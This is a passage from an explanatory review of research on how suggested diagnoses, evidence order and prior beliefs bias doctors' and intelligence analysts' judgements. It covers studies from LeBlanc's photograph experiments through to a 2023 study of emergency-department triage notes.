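Two specialists had agreed in advance on 21 signs of the correct diagnoses that were visible in the photographs, and 25 signs of the false diagnoses that a reader might wrongly report. The participants were 20 second-year medical students and 20 residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) who had spent 6 to 18 months in family medicine.

| | Students, correct diagnosis suggested | Students, false diagnosis suggested | Residents, correct diagnosis suggested | Residents, false diagnosis suggested |
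|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the correct diagnosis most likely | 80% | 7% | 81% | 13% |
| Rated the false diagnosis most likely | 3% | 67% | 0% | 69% |
| Reported signs of the correct diagnosis | 49% | 35% | 53% | 40% |
| Reported signs of the false diagnosis | 6% | 27% | 8% | 24% |

The false suggestion changed the signs that students and residents reported, but much less than it changed their conclusions. Even with a false diagnosis in mind, both groups reported a larger share of the real signs than of the false ones. Residents did no better than students, but LeBlanc notes that the gap in experience may have been too small to matter.

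Four of the real signs, such as the boy's swollen glands, were easy to mistake for signs of the false diagnosis. Students mislabeled these signs once in 40 readings when they had the correct diagnosis in mind. With the false diagnosis in mind, students mislabeled them 13 times in 40, and residents 18 times.

Some of these errors may reflect word choice more than perception. A student who expects kidney disease may see the same round face as another student but write "facial edema" (swelling) instead of "moon-shaped face" because that term fits the diagnosis. The label can still mislead a colleague. LeBlanc also cites a tanned man with stomach cancer whose skin some students described as jaundiced, or yellowed by liver disease, although the whites of his eyes were not yellow. But the suggested diagnosis made no clear difference to the false signs reported for that photograph overall.

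The instructions probably increased the effect. Before listing any signs, participants had to look at the photograph "to detect the features that would have led to the tentative diagnosis", which amounts to asking them to find support for that diagnosis. A doctor reading a referral letter is freer to doubt the diagnosis in it.

### The diagnosis without its history

The false histories were themselves evidence. The false history for the man with stomach cancer mentioned years of cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver that often precedes liver cancer, so anyone who believed it had good reason to lean towards liver cancer.

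To separate the two influences, LeBlanc paired each diagnosis with each history in an experiment with 40 students and 28 residents. The fairest comparison is between people who read the same true history and saw the same photograph but received different diagnoses. Among students, replacing the correct diagnosis with the false one cut the share who chose the correct disease from 69% to 24% and raised the share of false signs reported from 13% to 25%. Among residents, correct choices fell from 76% to 27% and false signs rose from 12% to 22%.

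LeBlanc expected people to report more of a disease's signs when the disease seemed more believable. For example, a doctor nearly sure of Cushing's disease would need less visual evidence to call a face moon-shaped. When the history also supported the false diagnosis, residents reported 35% of its signs instead of 22%, but students reported only 28% instead of 25%. LeBlanc concluded that having a diagnosis in mind matters more than how believable it is.

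LeBlanc's master's thesis, *The Effects of Manipulating the Degree of Belief in a Diagnostic Hypothesis* (1996), had reached a similar conclusion with novices, who reported more signs of a disease when they had it in mind, regardless of how strongly they believed the patient had it. If the strength of belief makes no difference, the effect is hard to defend as a reasonable use of a colleague's opinion, because a doubtful opinion should count for less than a convincing one.

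The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the doctoral thesis suggests. LeBlanc writes that changing the history altered the students' reports of correct signs by only 0.8 points, compared with 6.7 points for changing the diagnosis. But a table in the same thesis gives 5.9 points for the history, so the two changes had nearly the same effect on those reports.

Hannah and Brooks (2006) reproduced the effect in the laboratory, outside medicine, with unambiguous pictures, explicit sorting rules and no time pressure. Asking participants to first judge how likely an item was to belong to a suggested category was enough to bias them substantially towards that category.

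### Hearing the correct diagnosis second

LeBlanc came closest to testing for anchoring with a group of about 20 students, who studied each photograph with its history and diagnosis until they felt comfortable with the case. On the next page they read that the competing diagnosis was also possible. They listed the signs and rated both diagnoses only after that.

When the false diagnosis came first, 60% of the answers favoured it and 35% favoured the correct one. In the earlier experiment, where students never heard the correct diagnosis, the figures were 67% and 7%. Hearing the correct diagnosis second therefore helped, but mostly among students who would otherwise have chosen neither disease. When the false diagnosis came second, only 7% of the answers favoured it.

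Anchoring may not explain all of the gap between 60% and 7%, because the diagnosis that came first had a history written to support it and the other had only a name. Students therefore had more evidence for the first one, and a careful reader would also have preferred it. To isolate the effect of order, LeBlanc would have had to give everyone the same history.

LeBlanc concludes that students who had once seen a sign one way were "unable to unsee it". The counts for the four easily mistaken signs don't clearly support this. After a false diagnosis, students who also heard the correct one labelled these signs correctly in 23 of 40 readings and wrongly in 9, compared with 16 and 13 of 40 in the earlier experiment. Differences this small could be chance, but they are in the direction you would expect if students had revised what they saw. No student listed signs before the second diagnosis appeared,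 so the experiment could not show whether any one student had revised a reading.

### Chest X-rays and a one-line history

Norman and colleagues studied the same question in 1992 using bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways in very young children. Its five typical X-ray signs include over-inflated lungs and thickened airway walls, but none is unique to the disease.

Three leading children's radiologists (doctors who specialise in reading medical images) each read 50 X-rays twice, a week apart, without seeing any patient history. Half the X-rays came from children with bronchiolitis and half from healthy children. The radiologists only marked which signs were present. In 41 of the 150 pairs of readings, a radiologist changed at least four of the five signs between sessions, and in 34 of those 41 every change went in the same direction. If the radiologists had judged each sign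 separately, that would have happened about four times.

The same radiologists changed their readings towards bronchiolitis on some X-rays and towards health on others. A radiologist who was stricter in one session would also change several signs together, but always in one direction. The radiologists had apparently formed an opinion about the disease without being asked, and read the doubtful signs to match it.

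The researchers then gave 50 X-rays from the same set to four expert radiologists and four first-year residents, with a one-line history attached to each. On 26 ambiguous X-rays, half the readers saw "fever, cough, and tachypnea" (rapid breathing), which suggests bronchiolitis, and the other half saw "preoperative screen in a well child". Readers reported about half a sign more per X-ray when the history suggested illness, and the experts' ratings of the disease moved by half a point to one point on a six-point scale. The history affected residents and experts similarly.

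The increase in signs was statistically significant among the experts (p = 0.03), but only borderline when the researchers counted just the signs marked as definitely present (p = 0.09). The history may therefore have changed some answers from "absent" to "equivocal" more than it caused confident errors.

Among the experts, the effect came almost entirely from the healthy children's X-rays. They reported 28% of the possible signs on these X-rays when given a history of illness and 14% when given a history of good health. On the ambiguous X-rays of sick children, they reported 32% and 34%, respectively. Norman and colleagues compared these results with readings made without a history and suspected that the history of good health had mainly led experts to discount doubtful signs on healthy lungs. They call the comparison only suggestive because the readings without a history came from a separate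 exercise with partly different radiologists.

Fawver, Thomas and colleagues, in *Seeing isn’t necessarily believing*, have since studied how misleading information affects radiologists with different amounts of experience.

### Whether trusting the suggestion is a mistake

Doctors usually have good reason to trust a colleague's suggestion, and in these experiments the researchers encouraged that trust. LeBlanc began with two practice photographs that were easy to diagnose, so that the suggestions would seem plausible. Norman and colleagues gave accurate histories with the first seven X-rays. Participants who relied on later suggestions were using what they had learned about the source. Norman and colleagues agree, writing that radiologists normally receive valid histories, "that is, not from psychologists", and that there is no reason to consider it improper for radiologists to use them.

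Clinicians can also be right to let a diagnosis influence how they read a sign. Norman and colleagues point out that a heart can look enlarged on an X-ray because the patient was lying at an angle. If other evidence suggests heart disease, a heart that looks borderline on the X-ray is more likely to be enlarged.

A doctor who hears a diagnosis first risks counting it twice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a colleague's opinion makes Cushing's disease three times as likely as mumps, a probability of 75%. The boy's swollen face fits both diseases equally well, so the photograph should not change that probability. If the doctor calls the face moon-shaped because of the colleague's opinion, and then treats its shape as separate evidence favoring Cushing's by 4 to 1, the odds become 12 to 1, or 92%. The photograph doesn't justify the extra 17 points. A third doctor who reads both the opinion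 and the sign in the notes could make the same mistake without seeing the boy.

The experiments show the first half of this error, that suggestions change the signs people report, but not the second half, that people then use those signs to become more certain. LeBlanc suggests that the reported signs may explain part of the effect on the diagnosis, but the participants rated the diagnosis only once. To test the second half, researchers could ask doctors how likely the diagnosis is before and after they list the signs, using photographs that fit both diseases equally well.

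The trust argument has limits, because the photographs were supposed to be clear examples of the correct disease, and a doctor who trusts a colleague should still take account of a sign that contradicts the colleague's opinion. The residents missed 60% of the signs of the correct disease when given the false diagnosis and 47% when given the right one. Since they missed nearly half even with the right diagnosis, much of the difficulty had nothing to do with the false suggestion.

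### False suggestions compared with none

Most of LeBlanc's figures compare a false diagnosis with a correct one. The correct diagnosis helps, so the figures overstate the harm of the false one. Measuring that harm requires a group that receives no suggested diagnosis.

In a 1998 experiment that LeBlanc describes, Hatala, Norman and Brooks had medical students, residents and heart specialists read ten electrocardiograms. Some came with no history, and others came with a history that suggested either the correct diagnosis or a plausible wrong one. All three groups were most accurate with the helpful history and least accurate with the misleading one. The misleading history also led them to report more signs of the wrong diagnosis than with no history. This is better evidence of harm than the photographs provide, and it includes experienced specialists. However, heart specialists normally read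 an electrocardiogram alongside other information about the patient, so they had reason to use the history.

*Misleading one detail* surveyed 51 senior doctors in internal medicine, using written cases with and without one misleading detail. The doctors gave a wrong diagnosis in 90% of cases with the detail and 30% without it. Warning them that the information might be misleading did not help. The 60-point difference is large, but a detail that points to a particular disease deserves some weight, and the researchers chose details that pointed the wrong way. The doctors also had to form the wrong interpretation themselves, because they received a clue rather than a diagnosis.

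LeBlanc reports an experiment by Norman, Brooks, Colle and Hatala in which psychology students who had just learned to read electrocardiograms identified signs and diseases more accurately when they thought of a diagnosis first. Those who searched for signs first listed irrelevant ones, which they then had to explain. At least for beginners, this counts against trying to prevent any harm from early diagnoses by examining the evidence before thinking of a diagnosis. That remedy resembles Heuer's advice that intelligence analysts should suspend judgement for as long as possible.

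### Offering several diagnoses

Another possible remedy is to keep the alternative diagnoses in mind. LeBlanc taught 46 psychology students to recognise ten diagnoses on electrocardiograms, then suggested either the correct diagnosis or a plausible wrong one for each new recording. Some students knew that only three diagnoses were possible for each recording, while the rest had to consider all ten.

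The students chose the correct diagnosis 48% of the time when the suggested diagnosis was wrong, compared with 84% when it was right. They also reported 29% of the signs that would have fitted the wrong diagnosis but were absent from the recording, compared with 13% when the suggestion was right. Narrowing the choice to three diagnoses made no significant difference to either effect. LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues report the same result for an experiment of this design. LeBlanc suspects that the students were already considering the two or three most similar diagnoses, so the shorter list may have added little information.

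Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, tested a longer list of possible diagnoses with British family doctors in three online experiments. Earlier studies had found that doctors became more accurate when a computer offered a list at the start of a consultation, and the researchers wanted to know why. They expected the list to make doctors less certain of their first idea and more willing to change it.

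The analysis of the first experiment included 194 doctors. For each of two patients with chest pain or breathlessness, the doctors read a short description, wrote down a diagnosis and rated how certain it was. For one of the patients, they then had to spend at least ten seconds on a list of 18 or 23 diagnoses. They next received new information that fitted the most likely diagnosis but could also fit others, and decided whether to change their minds. Unlike LeBlanc's experiments, this one recorded the first interpretation before any further information arrived.

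Across the three experiments, the lists had no clear and consistent effect. The doctors had already written down a diagnosis before they saw the list, which may have committed them to it and weakened the list's influence. When the list included a doctor's own diagnosis, the doctor tended to ask for less information, to see that information as more supportive of the diagnosis, and to change the diagnosis less often. Kourtidis and colleagues treat this as a possible bias. Agreement from a computer can be a good reason for more confidence, but finding one's own diagnosis on a long list should add very little, because a long list will include most plausible diagnoses.

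Confidence had a much more consistent influence. Doctors who were more certain of their first diagnosis searched for less information, judged it with more bias and changed their minds less often. These are correlations, though, and some doctors may have been sure because they had recognised the illness correctly.

### A Norwegian experiment that found nothing

Bondevik and Frotvedt (2018), in *Biased Thinking in the Face of Uncertainty*, tested 128 Norwegian medical students for anchoring, confirmation bias and unwarranted confidence and found none of them. They tried to lead students towards a diagnosis by changing which symptoms came first in two written psychiatric cases, but did not give them a diagnosis beforehand. Students had to choose between dementia and depression in one case, and between bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder in the other.

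After reading the symptoms, the students gave a first diagnosis and rated their confidence. They then chose a question to ask the patient, received a deliberately vague answer and gave their diagnosis again. They repeated these steps once before moving on. The experiment took about ten minutes on phones and computers during a break between lectures.

In the first experiment, with 71 students, both groups read the same symptoms in different orders. On average, students chose the diagnosis that matched the earliest symptoms in exactly one of the two cases, as expected by chance. Given the uncertainty in that average, the order could still have shifted students' choices by up to about 17 percentage points, so the result rules out an effect as large as LeBlanc's but not a modest one.

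The second experiment, with 57 students, suggests that the manipulation was too weak. Bondevik and Frotvedt gave two symptoms of one diagnosis, followed by one symptom of the other. If the symptoms were equally strong, even an unbiased reader should have leaned towards the diagnosis with two. The students again chose that diagnosis in exactly half the cases. Most preferred depression and borderline personality disorder whatever the vignette emphasised, and Bondevik and Frotvedt acknowledge that the symptoms were not balanced. Since the students' choices did not change with the evidence, the experiment was unlikely to detect a subtler effect of the order in which it was presented.

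The students also had little to anchor on. Their confidence averaged only about 2.4 to 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, and they had the official diagnostic criteria for both diseases before they read the symptoms. LeBlanc's participants, by contrast, received the name of a disease and had to look for its signs.

The summary makes the other results sound more clearly negative than they are. In the second experiment, students chose questions that fitted their current diagnosis an average of 2.23 times out of four. No preference would give 2, and the difference narrowly missed significance. Confidence rose by about half a point among students who kept the same diagnosis and asked only about its symptoms, but there were only 20 of them, and a rise of that size could be chance (p = 0.07). The first experiment showed neither tendency. Bondevik and Frotvedt suggest that the patients' answers may have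 been too vague for anyone to misread as support for a diagnosis.

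## The same evidence in a different order

Bondevik and Frotvedt changed which symptoms their students read first and saw no effect, but the symptoms they used hardly affected the students' judgments. In two experiments that gave family doctors stronger evidence, the facts that came last had more influence, which is the opposite of what anchoring on a first interpretation would produce.

Both experiments used the reversed-order design, in which two groups get the same items in opposite orders, so only the order can explain a difference between their final judgements.

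### A model in which the last item wins

In 1992 the decision researchers Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model, which describes how people revise a belief as evidence comes in. A person holds a belief S between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Each item has a strength s, which is positive if the item supports the hypothesis and negative if it opposes it. The person treats the current belief as an anchor and adjusts it. In the simplest form:

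supporting evidence: new belief = S + (1 − S) × s

opposing evidence: new belief = S − S × |s|

A supporting item moves the person's belief a share s of the way to certainty. An opposing item has a negative s and reduces the belief by a share |s|, which is s without its minus sign. The full model also multiplies each adjustment by the person's sensitivity to supporting or opposing evidence, which ranges from 0 to 1. The simplest form sets both sensitivities to 1.

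Suppose someone starts at 0.5 and gets one supporting and one opposing item, each with a strength of 0.6.

| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, then opposition | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Opposition, then support | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

The person ends up on the side of whichever item came last. Under Bayes' rule, a move from 0.5 to 0.8 corresponds to evidence of 4 to 1, and an equally strong item on the other side would bring the person back to 0.5. In the model, the opposing item is worth 4 to 1 when it comes first but 8.5 to 1 when it comes second, because there is more belief to remove. According to Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, the model's central hypothesis is that the same contrary evidence has a greater impact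 when the anchor is larger.

If the supporting item has strength s and the opposing item strength t, support followed by opposition leads to S(1 − s)(1 − t) + s(1 − t), and the reverse order leads to S(1 − s)(1 − t) + s. The difference is s × t, whatever the starting belief S. Two items of 0.6 produce a gap of 0.36, while two items of 0.2 produce a gap of only 0.04. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) supports this pattern. In its experiments, people who judged conflicting evidence gave more weight to the latest item, especially when the items were further apart in value. Training did not remove the effect.

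If all the items point the same way, their order makes no difference. Two supporting items with strengths of 0.6 and 0.2 raise a person's belief from 0.5 to 0.84 in either order. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) describes the same prediction for auditors. An experiment on order effects therefore needs conflicting evidence.

### When the first item wins

The model predicts primacy in some conditions, such as when people give a single judgement after a short, simple series of items. In that case, they anchor on the first item and adjust once for all the later items together, instead of adjusting fully for each one.

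Primacy can also appear in a long series if attention fades. Suppose the person in the example gives the second item half its strength, 0.3 instead of 0.6. Support followed by opposition then leads to 0.56, and the reverse order to 0.44, so the first item has more influence. In this example, that happens only if the second item loses more than three eighths of its strength.

*Primacy Effects in Clinical Judgments of Contingency* (1988) reports a primacy effect in medical and nursing trainees. They judged how closely a clinical finding was associated with a disease after seeing a series of cases, and the earlier cases influenced them too much. The researchers traced this to inattention, which left the trainees with an inaccurate memory of how often each combination of finding and disease had occurred. People can stop paying attention without having settled on an interpretation, so a primacy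 effect alone doesn't prove that they anchored on one.

The model is more useful for showing how recency can arise than for forecasting it. Whitesmith pooled earlier order experiments in *Predicting Serial Position Effects* and concluded that the results undermine key assumptions of the model. The outcome probably depends on how much information people receive, what type it is, whether they must rely on memory and whether they must account for their judgement.

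### Doctors and the last thing they read

Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, gave family doctors a written case about a patient with a history of lung cancer, a new neurological disturbance that had passed, and a normal brain scan. The doctors estimated the probability of a brain tumour and of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. Lung cancer can spread to the brain, so the history makes a tumour more likely. Doctors who read about the cancer last gave the ischaemic attack a lower probability than those who read about it first.

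Some doctors gave a probability after each piece of information, and others gave only one at the end. Both groups showed recency, as did more and less experienced doctors. Chapman and colleagues point out that the belief-adjustment model predicts primacy for a single judgement at the end, so the second group's recency contradicts it. Those doctors may have revised their opinion as they read, even though nobody asked them to.

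Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998) ran a larger version, reported in *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*. They sent a questionnaire to 400 randomly selected family doctors, and 315 returned usable answers. The questionnaire described a young woman who had suddenly developed pain when urinating. One group received her history and physical examination, which suggested a urinary tract infection, followed by laboratory results that did not. The other group received the laboratory results first. The doctors estimated the probability of an infection after each step.

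| Estimated probability of infection | History and examination first | Laboratory results first |
|---|---|---|
| After the main complaint | 67.4% | 67.8% |
| After all the information | 50.9% | 59.1% |

The final gap of 8.2 percentage points was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The p-value implies a small standardised difference, about 0.25. Bergus and colleagues calculated the likelihood ratio that each doctor had in effect given the evidence. Doctors gave the history and examination less weight when these came first.

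These results are evidence against the idea that doctors generally cling to whatever they learn first, but they don't rule out anchoring on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Every doctor in the 1998 experiment heard the main complaint before anything else, and most probably thought of an infection at once. If they anchored on that idea, both groups did, so comparing the groups could not reveal it.

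The doctors may also have inferred something from the order itself. Case histories usually mention earlier illnesses before test results, so a doctor who finds lung cancer at the end may conclude that the writer put it there because it matters. That would be a sensible reading of an unusual document, but it would not apply to a patient who happens to mention the cancer last.

### Neutral findings that seem to support the favourite

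Doctors can be sensitive to the latest evidence and still misread some of it. *Information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments* (Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues, 2012) examines "information distortion", people's tendency to evaluate new information as supporting a belief they are already forming.

They gave 102 doctors three written cases, each with two competing diagnoses. In one, a tired patient could have diabetes or depression. Each case opened with a "steer", a set of findings that favoured one diagnosis. The doctors then read a series of neutral findings, or cues. After each cue, they marked on a scale how far it supported either diagnosis and updated their overall opinion.

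The researchers gave the same cues to 36 other doctors, in random order and separately from the patient cases, to find out how doctors would rate the cues without a favourite diagnosis. These doctors could not build up a picture of one patient, so the difference between their ratings and the main group's measures the distortion.

Doctors in the main group rated the neutral cues as favouring whichever diagnosis they already preferred. On a scale from −10 to +10, the average shift was 1.04 points (about 5% of the scale) among those with more than ten years in practice and 1.78 points (about 9%) among the others. The stronger a doctor's belief, the more distorted their rating of the next cue.

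This is closer to anchoring on an interpretation than anything in the order experiments, and the control group makes it more convincing than a comparison with the researchers' own opinion of each cue would be. But earlier findings can legitimately change what a later one means. Waking at night may be equally common in depression and diabetes, but a doctor who has just learned that the patient is constantly thirsty has some reason to suspect that a full bladder causes the waking. The control doctors could not consider such connections, so part of the shift may reflect good reasoning.

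In the last case, the doctors also read cues that contradicted the steer. Of those who had initially leaned the way the steer pointed, 56% stayed with that diagnosis. Doctors who distorted more were more likely to stay (odds ratio 1.4, plausible range 1.03 to 1.79), but the link could be very weak. The 56% is weak evidence of stubbornness, because an even split would not be surprising if the opening and closing cues were equally strong.

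Two later experiments reused the cases with 96 and 85 British family doctors. In the last case, all the doctors saw the same information, but the cues that formed the opening steer for some came at the end for others, where they contradicted the steer. Initially, 84% of the doctors in one experiment and 87% in the other favoured the steer's diagnosis. By the end, 33% and 35% still favoured it, while 54% in each experiment favoured the diagnosis that the closing cues supported.

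Those doctors also distorted information, mostly by underrating how much a cue supported the diagnosis they thought less likely. The distortion averaged about one point on an 11-point scale. They tilted neutral evidence towards the diagnosis they favoured but, on the whole, gave that diagnosis up when strong contrary evidence arrived. Distortion of this size seems to matter most while the evidence remains ambiguous.

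The doctors in the later experiments rated each diagnosis on its own scale, while those in 2012 used one scale that ran from one diagnosis to the other. Rating the less likely diagnosis separately might make people think about it more. In *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016) had 50 family doctors think aloud as they rated cues with one method or the other. The two groups spoke in favour of their preferred diagnosis equally often but differed in how often they spoke against the alternative. How researchers measure distortion may therefore affect how much they find.

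### Army analysts and three routes of attack

In *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989) gave US Army intelligence analysts a battlefield scenario and asked which of three routes the enemy would most likely take. The analysts worked in pairs and stated their confidence in their choice from 0 to 100. They then received three rounds of 15 reports each. In each round, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other and nine were neutral.

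The analysts were generally confident whatever they had chosen at the start, and their confidence tended to rise. At the end, they rated how much each report supported or contradicted their choice. They gave supporting reports significantly more weight than contradictory ones, which they often saw as neutral and sometimes as deliberate deception.

Sticking with the first choice was not an error here, because the reports supported the two leading routes equally. The rise in confidence may also be partly reasonable. Suppose a pair initially gave one route a 50% chance, another 30% and the third 20%. Reports that favour the two leading routes equally also count against the third. If they rule it out completely, the first route's probability rises to about 63% without any bias.

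The uneven weights are better evidence of bias, but unlike the 2012 experiment with doctors, this study had no control group to rate the reports without first choosing a route. The analysts also rated everything at the end, when they may have been justifying a choice they had already made. Enemies plant false reports to hide a route of attack, so an analyst with good grounds for the first choice can reasonably be more suspicious of reports that contradict it.

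### Scoring evidence against every hypothesis

Heuer, who used the blurred pictures to warn analysts against early hypotheses, proposed a remedy called the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis across the top of a table and every item of evidence down the side, then notes in each cell how consistent the item is with the hypothesis. Items that fit all the hypotheses equally well can be left out because they don't help to choose between them. The analyst favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most in its favour. Finally, the analyst checks how much the conclusion depends on a few items and lists future events that would change it.

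This should reduce order effects, because the scores add up to the same total in any order, but it only works if the analyst's current opinion does not affect the scores.

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) tested the method on an unresolved case, the 1989 explosion that killed crew members in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. A journal republished the study in 2008 with Lehner as first author. The 24 participants worked for a research company, and half had experience as intelligence analysts. They considered three explanations: a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device.

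Participants received 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round. A random half filled in the matrix as they read, while the others rated the evidence only at the end. The researchers arranged the items so that the early rounds favoured ramming and the planted device, but by the end friction had the least evidence against it.

| Average points | Matrix, after round 1 | Matrix, after round 4 | No matrix, after round 1 | No matrix, after round 4 |
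|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramming | 42.6 | 36.4 | 38.3 | 42.8 |
| Friction | 22.9 | 31.6 | 30.2 | 28.5 |
| Planted device | 34.5 | 32.0 | 31.5 | 28.7 |

In the group without the matrix, friction briefly overtook ramming after round 3, by 37.2 points to 35.3, but ramming finished ahead in both groups. Cheikes and colleagues consider this weak evidence of anchoring, partly because the participants did not always agree with the researchers about how strong each piece of evidence was. Friction rose by almost nine points in the matrix group and fell by almost two in the other, but individuals varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant.

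The researchers' ratings make the failure to switch to friction look even less like an error. Subtracting the evidence against each explanation from the evidence for it gives friction a score of 9.0, the planted device 7.75 and ramming 7.25. Friction leads clearly only if one looks mainly at the contrary evidence. The researchers describe their result as primacy, but nobody received the rounds in reverse, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of order from the effect of the evidence's content.

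They found a clearer bias in how participants rated new evidence. People who were more confident in an explanation after one round tended to rate the next round's evidence as more favourable to it. The correlation was 0.28 with the matrix and 0.36 without, which was not a significant difference. Participants reversed the meaning of an item in only 14 of 984 ratings. They mostly agreed on which way the evidence pointed but gave more weight to whatever supported their current belief.

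A person's background could produce some of the same correlation. An engineer who has seen static electricity cause fires may find friction plausible in round one and persuasive in round three, without the earlier opinion influencing the later one. Having each person rate the items both in and out of context would solve this problem. Having a separate group rate them in isolation would not solve it completely.

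The matrix seemed to help only the people with no experience of intelligence analysis, among whom the correlation was 0.19 with the matrix and 0.77 without it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.30 with the matrix and 0.18 without, a difference that could easily be chance. But the inexperienced group had just seven people with the matrix and five without. The researchers got a very small p-value by treating each person's nine correlations as if they came from different people, which makes the result look much firmer than it is.

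### Does the matrix make analysts more accurate?

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. They trained a random half in the method for half a day before the task, and trained the others afterwards.

The task concerned a captured man who belonged to one of four fictional tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts learned 12 facts about him, such as his language, and how common each was in every tribe. The correct answer was the tribe with 30% of the population, which was the most probable at 46% under Bayes' rule, assuming that the facts were independent of one another.

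| | Trained in the matrix | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 (36%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 (12%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 20 of 25 (80%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 (64%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |

The matrix did not make the analysts noticeably more accurate, and both groups did only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing. The groups were so small that the training could plausibly have changed accuracy by anywhere from about 24 percentage points worse to 29 better, so the experiment could have missed a useful improvement, though not a dramatic one.

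The trained analysts' neglect of tribe size mattered because the 12 facts alone favoured the smallest tribe about as strongly as the correct one, as dividing the published probabilities by the tribe sizes shows. Only the difference in size, 5% against 30%, made the correct tribe more likely. The method includes no guidance on how common a hypothesis was to begin with, so an analyst can follow every step and still overlook tribe size.

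Few analysts followed every step. Only five of the 25 trained analysts relied on contrary evidence alone, as the method requires. Most added up the evidence on both sides, which Dhami and colleagues consider a better strategy because it doesn't discard information. In the untrained group, 14 people drew, unprompted, a matrix with the hypotheses across the top, so the two groups differed less than intended.

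The analysts also had all the facts on paper from the start, so the experiment tests whether the method makes people more accurate, but not whether it makes them less attached to an early interpretation. Another experiment came closer to testing that. It used the version of the method that the UK Cabinet Office teaches to intelligence staff, and a scenario adapted from the American intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. The matrix did not significantly reduce order effects or confirmation bias. But an experiment of that size would detect a medium effect (a standardised difference of 0.5) less than half the time.

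There may have been little bias to remove in some of these tests. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect. Some had learned the method, and the others had received general information about biases. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, and they did not differ in how likely they thought the suspect was to be guilty. In another experiment, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets compared hypotheses. Of these, 66% weighed the evidence on both sides, and 19% relied on supporting evidence alone.

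Adjusting and averaging the British analysts' probabilities improved their accuracy more than the matrix did. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that the analysts assigned in the tribe experiment. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but often they did not, and the trained analysts were the less coherent group. Statistically adjusting the probabilities and then averaging them across analysts cut the error by 61%. This correction happens after the analysts have finished, so it does not depend on them noticing their own biases.

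## Triage notes and missed tests in emergency departments

Exercises on paper can show that an early suggestion changes what a doctor writes down, but not whether real patients miss tests because of it. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) looked for the effect in the records of people with heart failure who came to an emergency department short of breath. Heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, often causes breathlessness, but a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung, also often causes it. Such a clot can kill, and doctors are unlikely to find one unless they test for it.

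A triage nurse sees each patient first and types a short reason for the visit. For most of these patients the nurse wrote something like "shortness of breath", but for some the nurse also named congestive heart failure (CHF), as in "SOB/CHF". The researchers asked whether doctors looked for a clot less often when the note named heart failure.

### The records

The data came from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, and covered 108,019 visits to 104 facilities between 2011 and 2018. The patients were 72 years old on average, and 97.5% were men. The note mentioned heart failure in 4,392 visits, or 4.1%. The researchers left out patients in hospice care and anyone who had recently filled a prescription for a blood thinner. They also left out people who had seen a doctor elsewhere that day, because that appointment might have influenced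 the note.

The notes approximate an experiment in some ways. Every patient already had a diagnosis of heart failure on file, so writing "CHF" in the triage note added nothing to the medical history. The nurse wrote the note before the doctor saw the patient, so the doctor's own suspicions could not have shaped it. If some nurses add "CHF" out of habit and others don't, similar patients will get different notes, much as if a researcher had assigned the labels.

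But the labels were not assigned at random, so Ly and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients. They allowed for age, sex, race, the duration and severity of the heart failure, other heart and lung disease, low oxygen and any do-not-resuscitate order. They also included four of the seven items in the Wells score, a checklist for estimating the chance of a clot: an earlier clot, recent cancer, recent surgery and a fast heartbeat. They compared visits to the same doctor and allowed for the year, the month and weekends.

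### Fewer tests, and later ones

The researchers counted four kinds of test for a clot: a blood test called D-dimer, two types of lung scan and an ultrasound of the legs. They also counted tests for BNP, a substance whose level in the blood rises when the heart is under strain. The percentages and times below are adjusted.

| | Note names heart failure | Note does not | Difference before adjustment | Difference after adjustment (plausible range) |
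|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% | −5.2 points | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Time to the test, if tested | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes | +8.3 minutes | +15.5 minutes (5.7 to 25.3) |
| Tested for BNP | 78.0% | 71.1% | +10.4 points | +6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Clot found during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.19 points | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
| Clot found within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% | −0.09 points | +0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

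Doctors were about a third less likely to test the labelled patients for a clot. This is the most reliable result, because it comes from thousands of tests and barely changed after adjustment.

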